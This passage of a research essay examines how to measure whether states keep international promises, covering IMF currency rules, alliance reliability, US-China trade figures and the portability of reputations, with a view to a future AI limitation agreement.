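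To measure a treaty's effect, researchers need to know what its members would have done without it. They cannot assign states to treaties at random, as a medical trial assigns patients to a drug or a placebo, so they have to compare members with similar non-members or model the decision to join.

### The debate over IMF currency rules

Political scientists have debated the selection effect most thoroughly for an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule on currency. Article VIII of the Fund's founding treaty requires a government to let people obtain foreign currency for ordinary payments abroad, such as a bill for imports or interest on a loan. A government that is running out of dollars has an obvious reason to break this rule. Members choose when to accept the obligation and cannot formally withdraw afterwards. The Fund offers no direct reward for accepting it and has rarely punished violations.

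*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) argued that governments accept the IMF's Article VIII to reassure traders and investors, and then comply because breaking a public legal promise would damage their reputation. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76% (1,326 of 1,746) for countries that had not.

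Much of this 50-point gap reflects other differences between the two groups. After adjusting for economic growth, trade shocks, use of IMF loans and other factors, Simmons found that acceptance made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. The effect was largest soon after a country had lifted earlier restrictions.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found that the share of these countries with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the last few years before they accepted the obligation. After adjusting for economic conditions, the analysis found that the countries already behaved like members in those years. This is partly because IMF staff usually urged a country to accept the obligation only after it had removed most of its restrictions.

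Some of the reasons for accepting do not appear in any dataset, such as how strongly a finance minister believes in open markets. Von Stein therefore modelled two decisions together. In simplified form:

a country accepts Article VIII if (measured factors) + u > 0

a country restricts payments if (measured factors) + e > 0

Here u and e stand for everything missing from the data. If a belief in open markets raises u and lowers e, the two are negatively correlated, and an ordinary comparison will count the effect of the belief as an effect of the treaty. Among countries that had accepted, von Stein estimated this correlation at −0.53. After correcting for it, von Stein found that acceptance made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly *screens* governments,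 because joining takes effort and so shows investors which ones are serious.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, arguing that a treaty can both screen states and constrain the ones that join. Reforms made before acceptance might even be an effect of the treaty, if a government makes them in order to join. Von Stein had considered this possibility and doubted it, partly because countries were more likely to have restrictions in later years than in the year they accepted. A government that had reformed to build a reputation would have a strong reason not to relapse.

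Their statistical objections were stronger. One variable in von Stein's model predicted almost perfectly which countries had accepted, which makes the estimates unreliable. They also reran the model without its correction for unmeasured factors, and the estimated first-year effect rose only from about 10 points to 14. Most of the difference between the two studies therefore came from other choices, mainly how each treated the time since a country's last restrictions.

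Simmons and Hopkins then used another method, *matching*. They paired each six-year period in which a country accepted the obligation in the fifth year with a similar period in which a country did not accept it. The paired periods had the same record of restrictions over the first four years and were alike on many other measures, including openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, which served as rough signs of a government's will to liberalise. In the year after acceptance, countries that had accepted were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 43 points, so the effect could be slight or very large.

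The paper found matches for only 42 to 47 of the 100 countries that accepted during the period. In one matched sample, about 66% of the countries that were going to accept still had restrictions the year before, so the 24-point drop describes a group in which most countries still had restrictions to remove. The IMF generally did not let a country accept while it kept restrictions, so some of the drop may have come from meeting that condition rather than from the legal duty. Matching also cannot rule out differences that nobody measured, as the paper acknowledges.

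Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) returned to the dispute in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*. Their model, like von Stein's, allows for unmeasured factors, but it makes weaker assumptions about how those factors behave. They concluded that both sides were partly right. Acceptance reduced the chance of restrictions by 5.9 points for the countries that accepted. It would have reduced it by 10.5 points for the countries that stayed out, so they would have had to change more.

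| Study | How it dealt with selection | Effect on the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Adjusted for measured differences | Up to 27 points lower, fading over about five years |
| Von Stein | Modelled unmeasured differences | 13 points lower in the first year, then almost nothing |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matched similar countries | 24 points lower in the year after acceptance |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Modelled unmeasured differences with weaker assumptions | 6 points lower on average, lasting about ten years |

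A weakness of the newest estimate is its assumption that neighbouring countries' behaviour affects a government's restrictions only by changing how likely it is to accept Article VIII. But Simmons had found that governments are more likely to comply when others in their region do, and had argued that investors forgive violations when all the countries nearby are violating too.

All four studies find that the promise had some effect, but their estimates of its size differ by a factor of four. The raw gap of 50 points was at least twice as large as most of the adjusted estimates. An unadjusted compliance rate, like the WTO rates of 80% or 90%, is therefore weak evidence of how much a legal promise changes what a government does.

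### A review of 224 studies

Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law, led a ten-year project to collect the quantitative research on whether treaties work. According to his article for Democracy Without Borders, the team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 evaluations. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in 2022, combined the estimates from the 82 better studies and found consistent benefits only from treaties on trade and finance.

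The test was whether a treaty achieved its purpose, such as more trade or better health, not whether states complied with it. A state could keep every promise in a badly designed treaty without changing anything, and a good treaty could still help even if a state broke some of its promises.

Trade and finance treaties may have done better for several reasons. A country that opens its market usually benefits from doing so, and its exporters will lobby to keep the deal. Its partners can quickly see from customs records whether it has raised its tariffs, and those harmed can raise theirs in return. By contrast, a government that violates human rights by mistreating its own citizens does little direct harm to the other members of a treaty, so they have less reason to retaliate. Selection could also explain part of the result, since countries that expect to trade more with each other are more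 likely to sign trade agreements.

The review also compared features that negotiators can choose when they write a treaty, and only enforcement showed potential to make treaties work better in other fields, including the environment, human rights and security. Poirier and Hoffman based advice to governments on this finding in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. "Enforcement" can be fairly mild here. The protocol for a closely related review, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, counts public "naming and shaming" as enforcement, along with fines and legal penalties.

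This result only moderately favours Downs, Rocke and Barsoom over Chayes and Chayes. States may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case enforcement clauses would be correlated with success without causing it. The review also found that successful treaties seemed to work by changing what governments regard as normal rather than through slower legal processes. This finding is closer to the view of Chayes and Chayes.

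### How often allies keep their promises

Alliances are a harder test than currency rules because honouring one can mean going to war. In 1980 the political scientist Alan Sabrosky found that allies had fought alongside each other in about 27% of the wars that tested them. But in 2000 Leeds, Long and Mitchell found that states had kept their alliance promises about 75% of the time between 1816 and 1944.

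The main difference was that they read the treaties. Many alliances require help only against a particular enemy, or only if someone attacks the ally first. For example, Italy stayed neutral in August 1914 although it was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary. The alliance required Italy to help only if another power attacked its partners without provocation, and Austria-Hungary had started the war by attacking Serbia. Counting only who fought beside whom would make this look like a failure to keep the agreement.

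Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended the count to 2003 and found that states had kept their alliance promises only about half the time. The rate was 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards, so most of the gap between their overall figure and the earlier 75% comes from adding the later period. The rest presumably comes from differences in data and coding. In *Measuring alliance reliability*, a review for Norway's defence research institute, Storm (2023) also notes that recent studies find a low rate.

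These rates may understate how reliable alliances have been since 1945, because they cover only alliances that a war tested, and attackers prefer victims whose allies look unlikely to help. Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are firm and 20 are doubtful. Attackers test 2 of the firm alliances, and both hold. They also test 10 of the doubtful ones, and 2 hold. The measured rate is 4 out of 12, or 33%, although 80% of the alliances were firm. NATO barely appears in such figures because no state has launched a full-scale attack on a member's territory in Europe or North America.

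Selection thus leads these statistics to overstate how much treaties cause their members to comply and to understate how reliable allies are. Studies of an AI limitation agreement could have the first problem if they counted states that had never planned a training run above the limit, and the second if they covered only suspicious sites.

*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Brett Ashley Leeds, 2003) examines why some states break their alliance commitments, and again finds that about 75% of commitments are honoured. Major powers and non-democracies broke their promises more often, apparently because doing so harms them less. Other states tended to break theirs when their military power or political system had changed since they signed. The finding about major powers applies to both the United States and China.

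### Democracies and changes of leader

Some scholars expect democracies to keep their commitments better than other states, because courts and voters can hold leaders to them. Others expect democracies to do worse, because elections bring in leaders who did not make those commitments. Gaubatz (1996) found that alliances between democracies last longer than other alliances, but an alliance can last for decades without any member having to honour it.

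In a post for the blog Political Violence at a Glance, Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies appear to be better allies only because their promises are rarely tested. Peaceful surroundings make a country more likely to become democratic, and less likely to need help from its allies or have to help them. This is also a selection effect, but it comes from a country's location rather than its decision to sign.

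In the currency data, Braumoeller and colleagues also found no statistically significant link between how democratic a country was and whether it restricted payments. Simmons did find that countries with a reputation for the rule of law at home complied better. The rule of law is distinct from democracy, since a government can win fair elections and still ignore property rights.

A strong legal system does not always make a state keep its treaties. In 1971 Congress allowed American companies to import chrome from white-ruled Rhodesia despite binding United Nations sanctions, and a US appeals court ruled the next year that Congress could override a treaty. Chayes and Chayes cite the case in doubting that democracies are more law-abiding than other states.

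The clearest evidence on changes of leader again comes from alliances. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found in 2009 that non-democracies were more likely to violate alliances when a new leader depended on different social groups from the previous one, while such changes made no clear difference in democracies. Braumoeller and colleagues suggest that changes of government may also weaken compliance with Article VIII, but this is an untested guess about a pattern in their data.

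This evidence suggests that a change of leadership would put an agreement at greater risk in Beijing than in Washington, but the recent American record suggests the opposite. In 2018 Donald Trump left the nuclear deal that Barack Obama had made with Iran in 2015, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits. The United States also left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined it in 2021 under Joe Biden and left again in January 2026 under Trump. Leaving the Paris agreement was lawful, so a study that counts only violations would not count it. But if the United States lawfully left an AI agreement, a partner that had limited its own AI companies in return for an American promise would still lose what it was promised.

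## Why the records are hard to compare

Studies of many treaties at least apply one rule to every case, but the trade and technology records do not. China reached 57% of its Phase One target, the EU is buying American energy at about 44% of its promised rate, and governments that lost WTO cases complied about 80% of the time. These percentages can't be used to rank the three records, because the promises differed in kind and different people measured compliance by their own rules.

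### Ten cases, six questions

| Case | Who set the target? | Who counted? | Did both sides confirm the text? | Could the government itself deliver? | Conditional on the other side? | Could a breach be hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase One purchases | Both governments | Both customs services | Yes | For some goods | Partly | No |
| Soybeans, 2025–28 | US announced it | US officials, traders | No | Largely, through state buyers | China says yes | No |
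| Other farm goods, 2026–28 | US announced it | US officials | No | For some goods | China says yes | No |
| Rare earths | US, with no published amount | US officials | No | Yes | Unclear | Partly, as slow licensing |
| EU energy purchases | Both, in a joint statement | European Commission, outside analysts | Yes | No | Implicitly, on a US tariff cap | No |
| Audit access since 2022 | US law, then a joint protocol | US inspectors | Yes | Yes | Yes, on Chinese shares staying listed | With difficulty |
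| Subsidy reports | WTO rules | Other WTO members | Yes | Yes, with enough staff | No | Yes |
| China's missile pledges | China, under US pressure | US intelligence agencies | Partly | Partly | China linked them to US arms sales to Taiwan | Yes |
| 2015 hacking pledge | Both governments | Security companies, US agencies | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| US tariff limits | US, in WTO talks | Any trading partner, WTO panels | Yes | Yes | Only with WTO permission | No |

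The two governments at least agreed on what China had promised in the Phase One deal. Malay Mail (2020) reports that China's finance ministry published a Chinese version with the same amounts and dates as the American one. Under the *Phase One Agreement* (2020), the United States had to take "appropriate steps" to make its goods available, and China could request consultations if American actions were hindering its purchases, so the table calls the pledge partly conditional. Before the deal was final, a Chinese policy adviser told MNI, a financial news service, that Beijing might be unable to order its companies to buy enough.

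Only Washington announced the soybean figure, and American officials now judge whether China has met it. *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful* (Good, 2026) reports that Beijing has made further farm purchases conditional on tariff cuts, which were still pending in mid-November.

Purchases are easy to count, but a government often cannot make them happen. It has more control over its own licences, subsidies and hackers, but outsiders struggle to observe these. Tariffs are an exception, because a government sets them itself and every importer sees the result. Audit access became another exception once inspectors could read the files. For most of the other promises, the results that are easiest to measure are the weakest evidence of a government's intentions.

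### Why American and Chinese trade figures differ

The Phase One text made both countries' official trade data the evidence of compliance. If the two sets led to different conclusions, the governments had to consult. Bown (2021), in *US-China phase one tracker*, therefore kept two counts for goods. For 2020, in billions of dollars:

| | US export figures | Chinese import figures |
|---|---|---|
| All listed goods: 2017 level | 95.1 | 109.2 |
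| All listed goods: target | 159.0 | 173.1 |
| All listed goods: purchases | 94.0 | 99.9 |
| Share of target | 59% | 58% |
| Farm goods: 2017 level | 20.9 | 24.1 |
| Farm goods: target | 33.4 | 36.6 |
| Farm goods: purchases | 27.3 | 23.6 |
| Share of target | 82% | 64% |

For all listed goods together, the choice between American and Chinese figures hardly matters, because the Chinese numbers are higher in both years. But for farm goods, China delivered about half of the promised increase in the first year by American figures and none of it by Chinese figures.

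Timing probably explains most of this difference. American soybeans leave port mainly in autumn and winter, so a cargo that sailed in December 2020 counted as a 2020 export for the United States and a 2021 import for China. In the first three months of 2021, China recorded $13.9 billion of listed farm imports, while the United States recorded only $7.8 billion of exports. Over the whole 15 months, the Chinese total is higher, at $37.5 billion compared with $35.1 billion.

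Shipping and insurance costs could explain the $2.4 billion farm gap. American officials value exports at the dock before loading, while Chinese customs officers include shipping and insurance in the value of imports. Global Policy Journal's *Is the US-China trade war spoiling international trade statistics?* cites an OECD estimate that these costs average 6.5% of the value of imported goods in US–China trade. The farm gap is 6.4% of the Chinese total, though the close match is partly luck.

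The two sets of figures also differ because some goods are shipped through third places. If an American company sells goods to a trader in Hong Kong, US records may list Hong Kong as the destination, but Chinese customs officers record the goods as American when they enter the mainland. US export figures also include foreign goods that only pass through the United States, while China attributes those goods to the country that made them.

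In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Second Phase Report on the Statistical Discrepancy of Merchandise Trade* (2012), American and Chinese officials tried to reconcile their countries' trade figures. For 2010, China's figure for imports from the United States was $10.2 billion, or 10%, higher than the American export figure. Correcting for freight removed about $5 billion of the gap, but taking re-exported foreign goods and some smaller items out of the American figure added almost $7 billion, which left $12.1 billion unexplained. Timing and shipments through third places may account for some of the rest, but the officials had no data on either. The gap had grown by 2018, for which Congressional Research Service's *What's the Difference?* (2019) lists $120.3 billion of American exports to China and $155.1 billion of Chinese imports from the United States, a difference of 22% of the Chinese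 figure.

All these causes are innocent, but figures can also change when someone gains from a false entry, as records of Chinese exports to the United States show. Peters reports in *China's Customs-BOP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* that from 2010 to 2019 the United States recorded on average about 14% more imports from China than China recorded as exports, but that since 2020 it has recorded about 3.5% less. Clark and Wong (2021), in *Did the U.S. Bilateral Goods Deficit With China Increase or Decrease*, estimated that the gap had shifted by $88 billion by the end of 2020. They attributed $55 billion of this to American importers who under-declared goods to avoid tariffs, and $12 billion to Chinese tax changes that encouraged exporters to report more. Peters is more cautious, because the pandemic and the relocation of factories could also have moved the figures. Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion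 Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026) reports that China's figure for 2025 exceeded the American one by a record $112 billion.

Chinese importers who pay duty on American goods have a similar reason to undervalue them, which would make China's purchases look smaller in its own statistics. American export records are also incomplete because exporters do not file all the required documents, according to the U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services* (2026).

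The United States and Canada have largely avoided this problem by sharing data. The United States bases its figures for exports to Canada on Canada's import records, adjusted for inland freight and re-exports. The Phase One negotiators could also have agreed on one set of figures, which would have avoided the question of whether China made half of its promised farm purchases in 2020 or none.

### How the more honest group can look worse

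Customs officers see most soybean cargoes, but nobody sees most of the missile parts or stolen files that cross a border. Comparing fields with such different detection rates can reverse the true order:

observed cheating = share that cheat × share of cheats caught

A group of states that cheats less can have a worse record if its cheating is detected more often. Suppose that 20% of the states in one group cheat and their partners catch a quarter of the cheaters, so the observed cheating rate is 5%. In a second group, only 10% cheat, but inspectors catch 90% of the cheaters, so the observed rate is 9%.

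Dividing the observed rates by the detection rate would correct them, but researchers seldom know the detection rate, which is also why estimates of chip smuggling vary so widely. False accusations add a second error. Suppose accusers wrongly name 5% of the states that comply. In the first group, where 80% of states comply, that adds 5% × 80% = 4 percentage points, so the observed rate rises to 9% and four in nine accusations are false.

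American inspections of Chinese audits show how better detection can make a record look worse. While the US audit oversight board could not read mainland audit files, it published almost no findings on the quality of those audits. Once it could, it found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits it examined in mainland China and Hong Kong. A researcher who counted published faults would wrongly conclude that Chinese auditing got much worse in the year China began to cooperate.

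It is hard to say whether detection bias favours China or the United States overall. The United States imposes tariffs by public order, so its trading partners can find nearly every breach of its tariff limits. But if Chinese officials phone a state company and tell it to stop buying from a country, the call may leave no record. The bias probably favours the United States on weapons exports. American intelligence agencies watch Chinese firms closely and the US government publishes some of what they find, while China publishes much less about American firms.

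### Accusers as sources

Most findings that a state broke its promise come from the government that says it was harmed. American officials supplied the figure for rare-earth shipments, most of the evidence on missile parts and the conclusion that China had resumed commercial hacking. China's commerce ministry is the main source for the accusation that American chip controls broke a consensus between the two leaders. The accusing government often knows more than anyone else about what happened, so its evidence matters, but it also chooses when to complain and how strongly.

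The US Trade Representative's office changed its position on China's Phase One purchases, although they remained about as far below target. In June 2020, when the Trump administration was defending the deal, Robert Lighthizer, who led the office and had negotiated the deal, called the method behind Bown's tracker "childish" (Fortnam 2020, *USTR*). The tracker showed China far behind. In early 2022, under Biden, a deputy head of the same office said it was "really clear" that China had not met its commitment (Lawder, *U.S. December Exports to China Drop, Cementing 'Phase 1' Purchases Shortfall*). Purchases had reached 54% of the pro-rated target by the end of June 2020 and ended at 57%.

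An accuser may understate a breach as well as exaggerate one, so its statements deserve more weight when they go against its interests. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) accuses exporters of sending Chinese goods through other countries to avoid American tariffs, but acknowledges that the trade figures do not show that all of the diverted trade was illegal. The American auditors' finding that their own government had failed to report 27 export refusals is unusually credible for the same reason.

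WTO panels are more neutral because they hear both sides, but they rule only on the complaints that governments choose to bring.

### Famous failures and unequal breaches

The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2021) asks the same 12 questions about each of four cases: German rearmament after the First World War, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq's weapons programmes and North Korea's nuclear programme. This is a good way to compare cases, and the results can help a government decide how to respond to cheating. However, they cannot show how often states cheat, because all four cases involve violations.

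People who argue from a few well-known examples tend to overlook the cases in which export controls worked. The Toshiba sale is famous because two governments approved exports that they should have stopped. When an official reads an application properly and refuses it, there is no sale for historians to write about.

Breaches also differ in size. By the Trump administration's count, China carried out at least 50 of the 57 technical commitments on farm trade in the Phase One deal. If the purchase pledge, which China broke, counts as a 58th commitment, China kept about 86% of them. If commitments are weighted by the money at stake, the purchase pledge probably outweighs most of the others and China's record looks far worse. A dataset could likewise count a subsidy report that arrives a year late and American tariffs on most of the world's goods as one breach each, although the tariffs did far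 more harm.

A researcher can openly choose how much weight to give each promise and test whether the result depends on those weights, but no set of weights is right for every purpose. For example, a soybean farmer and a missile analyst have good reasons to weight China's promises differently.

### What would have happened without the promise

Russia easily met its target under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Meyer's *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* explains that the treaty measured emissions against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia's emissions had already fallen a long way. This baseline made the target easy, so Russia's perfect compliance is no evidence that the treaty changed anything. This problem differs from the selection effect, in which states join because they expect to comply.

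According to a summary on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Lisa Martin has argued that compliance is therefore the wrong thing to study for finding out what international law causes. Putnam (2019), in *Resurrecting Compliance*, calls abandoning the study of compliance an over-correction that makes it harder to see how law affects behaviour. Putnam's position seems more useful for deciding whether to trust a partner. A government needs to know whether its partner will stay under a limit, even if the partner would have done so without an agreement. It also needs to know whether the partner would keep the promise once it became hard to keep, which a compliance rate alone can't show.

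For the Phase One purchases, the answer depends on which alternative one imagines:

| Compared with | Purchases over 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|
| Two more years at the 2017 level | About $14 billion lower |
| Two more years at the 2019 level | About $14 billion higher |
| No trade war, with exports growing in line with the wider market | About $65 billion lower |

The second row uses Bown's figure for 2019, when the trade war had already cut purchases. That row suggests the deal may have helped a little, while the third row suggests the trade war and the deal together did harm.

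China may also have made some of its purchases to meet an older WTO commitment. Bown notes that China's corn and wheat imports rose after it began to comply with a WTO ruling on its grain import quotas. Its imports from countries other than the United States were about 350% higher than in 2017 for corn and 200% higher for wheat. The Phase One deal did not cover those countries, so China would probably have bought more American grain even without the deal.

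### Comparisons that survive

The best comparisons hold most of the columns in the first table constant. In China's audit inspections before and after the 2020 American law, for example, the same state made the same kind of promise to the same partner, and the main change was the penalty for refusing. The end-use checks before and after October 2022 allow a similar comparison, although the end of China's pandemic restrictions makes the cause of any change harder to identify. Both comparisons leave other causes possible, but they avoid comparing promises about very different things, such as missile parts and soybeans.

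Bown's tracker also allows a comparison between goods on the Phase One list and goods left off it. Buyers of both faced the same pandemic and trade war. In 2020, American exports of listed goods to China were 1% below their 2017 level, while exports of unlisted goods were 12% below theirs. Chinese import figures show a fall of 9% for listed goods and 23% for unlisted goods. Listed goods did better in both sets of statistics, so the direction of the result does not depend on which set is used.

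China had promised to buy an extra $63.9 billion of goods in 2020. If purchases of listed goods would otherwise have followed the same trend as purchases of unlisted ones, the promise added about $10 billion that year according to American figures, or $16 billion according to Chinese figures. These estimates may be too high, because buyers could have switched from unlisted goods to listed ones, and strong demand for pork would have raised sales of listed goods anyway. The grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX would have lowered the estimates by reducing sales of listed goods.

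Comparing different states under the same WTO procedure is also reasonable, because an outside panel judges each state and each faces the same form of retaliation. The comparison supports a limited conclusion about how the United States and China responded to rulings before 2019, but it can't be extended to missile exports or to the rare-earth promises China made in 2025 and 2026, which no panel has judged.

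A single compliance score for a country would have to combine all of these. Even within farm trade, China's record in autumn 2026 was mixed. Good (2026) reports in *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying* that new soybean sales to China had picked up while its purchases of other American farm goods were heading for a seven-year low. An average of the two would depend on the weight given to each and would not predict either one.

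A score that ranked China against the United States would also have to compare different promises. China promised to buy stated amounts of American goods, while the United States made no comparable pledge. Including purchases would leave nothing to enter for the United States, but excluding them would drop the Chinese promises with the best data.

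## Whether a record in one field predicts conduct in another

Even a fair assessment of how well China or the United States had kept its trade promises would help predict its conduct under an AI agreement only if reliability is a general trait of the state. In that case, a government that fell short on promised farm purchases would also be more likely to cheat on an arms limit. If reliability depends instead on what each agreement requires a state to give up and who checks compliance, a trade record mainly helps predict conduct under other trade agreements.

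There is a fair amount of research on whether other governments expect a state that broke one promise to break another, but very little on whether it actually does, at least across different fields. Arguments about states' records often mix up these two questions.

### The case for a single reputation

A state's *reputation* for compliance is what others believe about its reliability based on its past behaviour. The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that governments follow international rules partly to protect their reputations, and not only because they fear retaliation, and Chayes and Chayes took a similar view. Retaliation comes from the injured party, but any potential partner may hear of a breach and become warier of the state that committed it. If those partners are right to react this way, a state's breach of one promise is evidence about whether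 it will keep its others.

Some of the best evidence that reputations matter comes from government debt. Lenders have few ways to force a foreign government to repay, yet governments usually do. *Reputation and International Cooperation* (Tomz 2007) argues that they repay to protect their reputation with investors, and tests this with data from archives in nine countries, covering all sovereign borrowers over three centuries.

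In this theory, investors know little about a first-time borrower, so they charge it more interest until it has built a record of repayment. After that, its reputation changes only when it does something investors did not expect. If they thought a government would pay only in good times, a default during a depression hardly changes their opinion, but continued payment improves it. Argentina kept paying in the 1930s, when most of Latin America defaulted. It paid American bondholders as well as British ones, although Britain bought far more of its exports and so had more power to punish it through trade. Tomz found strong support for the theory, and little for the rival view that creditors enforced repayment with gunboats or trade sanctions.

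Newer data on loans from individual creditors suggest that the penalty for default is milder than economists used to think. About two-thirds of governments that default get some new credit from private foreign lenders within a year, before they have settled with their old creditors. The investors Tomz studied were also using a record on debt to predict repayment of debt, so their behaviour is good evidence that reputations form and last, but not that they carry over to promises about missiles or computer chips.

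The legal scholar Andrew Guzman argued in *How International Law Works* (2008) that breaking an agreement damages a state's reputation most for similar agreements and less for more different ones. Some of the damage still extends to many other kinds of agreement, because a breach suggests that the government cares less than others do about future cooperation of any kind.

### The case for several reputations

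Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that all but the newest states have several, often quite different, reputations. For example, the United States had paid its NATO bills but was behind on its United Nations dues. Officials at each organisation based their plans on how the United States treated that organisation and had no reason to consider its average record. A state's compliance rate varies across its commitments, so its reliability is not a matter of national character.

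On one account, the burden of keeping an agreement changes over time, and a state breaks the agreement when that burden exceeds what the agreement is worth to it. A breach should therefore lower observers' expectations only for agreements that similar events would make burdensome and that the state values no more than the one it broke.

How much a state values each agreement affects what breaking one predicts about the other. Suppose a recession makes two agreements costly to keep, and the cost is the same for both and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. The state values one agreement at 10 and the other at 3. It breaks the more valued one only if the cost exceeds 10, which has a probability of 2/12, or 17%, and it then breaks the less valued one too. If observers see it break the less valued one, they learn only that the cost exceeds 3, so the chance that it also breaks the more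 valued one rises only to 2/9, or 22%. If unrelated events drive the two costs, that chance stays at 17%.

By this reasoning, a missed soybean target is weak evidence about an AI agreement. The cost of buying soybeans depends on prices and tariffs, whereas the risk of accepting an AI limit depends largely on what the other side might be building. A government would presumably also value a working AI agreement more than a farm deal. But some events would affect both, such as a crisis over Taiwan, which could make Beijing less willing to buy American crops or admit American inspectors. Downs and Jones themselves think that breaches of trade and security agreements have wider implications than breaches of environmental or human rights agreements, because the shocks behind them, such as recessions, also affect other fields.

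Governments sometimes respond to a breach in one field with penalties in another. Downs and Jones call this *linkage* and argue that it usually has nothing to do with reputation. A government that feared another breach would cut back cooperation where a breach would hurt it most, while one that wanted to apply pressure would cut back where that would hurt the other side most. When the United States threatened to oppose China's entry into the WTO over human rights, it did not back away from arms or environmental agreements with China, so it probably did not think China had become less reliable in general.

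The argument rests on theory and a few examples. Downs and Jones acknowledge that little is known about how closely the burdens of compliance in different fields are correlated, and that governments may not draw distinctions as fine as the theory requires.

### States, governments and leaders

Even within one field, a record may belong to a government that has since left office. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, points out that states outlast the people who decide whether to comply. A president with two years left may ignore damage to the state's reputation that a successor will have to deal with.

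What observers infer from a breach depends on why they think it happened. Brewster illustrates this with the US treatment of detainees at Guantánamo Bay under George W. Bush. If observers blamed that administration's views, a new president could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed what American voters would tolerate, repairing it would take several elections. If they blamed the power that the US constitution gives any president in wartime, repairing it might require changing the system. In that last case the reputation belongs to the state, but it gives a president little reason to comply because a president can do so little to change it.

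Brewster also disputes Guzman's claim that a breach makes a state look less reliable in general. A newly elected Green government, for example, may break a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules but keep environmental treaties better than its predecessor did. In *Unpacking the State's Reputation* (2009), Brewster adds that scholars tend to attribute any compliance they cannot otherwise explain to reputation, which makes their theories impossible to refute.

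Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) ran two survey experiments, one about a conflict between the United States and Iran, to test whether people attach reputations to countries or to leaders. Participants relied heavily on the country's past behaviour and moderately on the leader's. The leader's record mattered more when the leader had more influence over policy.

If governments reason similarly, Xi Jinping's own record should count for a lot. He has led China since 2012, through the hacking pledge, the Phase One deal and the Busan truce. The missile pledges of 1992 to 2000 were made under Jiang Zemin, so they are weaker evidence about Xi but may still be informative about the Chinese state.

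### Lessons from military crises

The fiercest debate about reputation concerns *resolve*, a state's willingness to fight, rather than its record of keeping agreements. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer studied crises before the First World War and argued that people attribute behaviour they dislike to the actor's character and behaviour they like to circumstances. An adversary can therefore gain a reputation for resolve by standing firm, but not a reputation for weakness by backing down. By the same logic, American officials would attribute a Chinese breach to China's character and Chinese compliance to the pressure China was under.

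Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat by the other side's current power and interests, not its past conduct. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev issued ultimatums over Berlin from 1958 and let the deadlines pass. Press found that Western officials nevertheless took his threats more seriously as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that officials learn about another state's interests partly from its past actions, so the two explanations overlap. Studying crises may also create the same selection problem as counting alliances tested by war, because a state with a strong reputation may face few challenges. In their statistical analysis, a state's conduct in past disputes was closely linked to whether others later started disputes with it, even when the circumstances differed. In *War on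 the Rocks*, they also cite research showing that governments that concede to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges.

A later review by Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2021), *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, describes growing agreement among scholars that reputation matters under some conditions. One condition may be that the two situations involve similar costs, as Downs and Jones argued for treaties. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* reports experiments in which people used a leader's choices at home to predict the leader's resolve abroad, especially when those choices were prominent and had costs like those of an international crisis. Soviet officials reportedly judged Ronald Reagan's resolve this way in 1981, when he dismissed striking air traffic controllers.

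### Whether other states avoid a violator

Alliances offer a more direct test of reputations for keeping promises. *The Costs of Reneging* (Gibler 2008) found that leaders whose states had broken alliance commitments during their time in office were less likely to form new alliances. *Previous commitments & future promises* (Kimball and Alatassi 2009) objected that this analysis did not consider how power and democracy might alter the effect. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (Crescenzi et al. 2012) also found that states take a potential ally's record into account. But *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (Narang and LeVeck 2019) notes that states continue to ally with unreliable partners.

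One reason may be that governments make allowances for hard times. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that a breach in easy times is more informative than one in hard times, when even a reliable ally might fail. They found this pattern in data on alliances and in an experiment with experienced foreign-policy decision-makers. China's Phase One record would look better under this rule than its raw percentage suggests, because a pandemic began weeks after the signing.

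Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, studied whether a state's exit from a treaty makes the remaining members ratify fewer of the other treaties to which it belongs. The data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010 and 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave. Schmidt compared the remaining members with similar states that had never joined the treaty. Over the seven years from the exit, members ratified 7.9% fewer of the leaver's other treaties than the comparison implied. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368.

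States outside the treaty did not react, even though the exits were public. If leaving had damaged a general reputation for reliability, they should have become warier too. Schmidt concludes that members react because the exit broke a commitment made to them and sometimes harmed them. The effect also persisted when the leaver changed leaders, which fits poorly with the idea that reputations belong only to particular governments.

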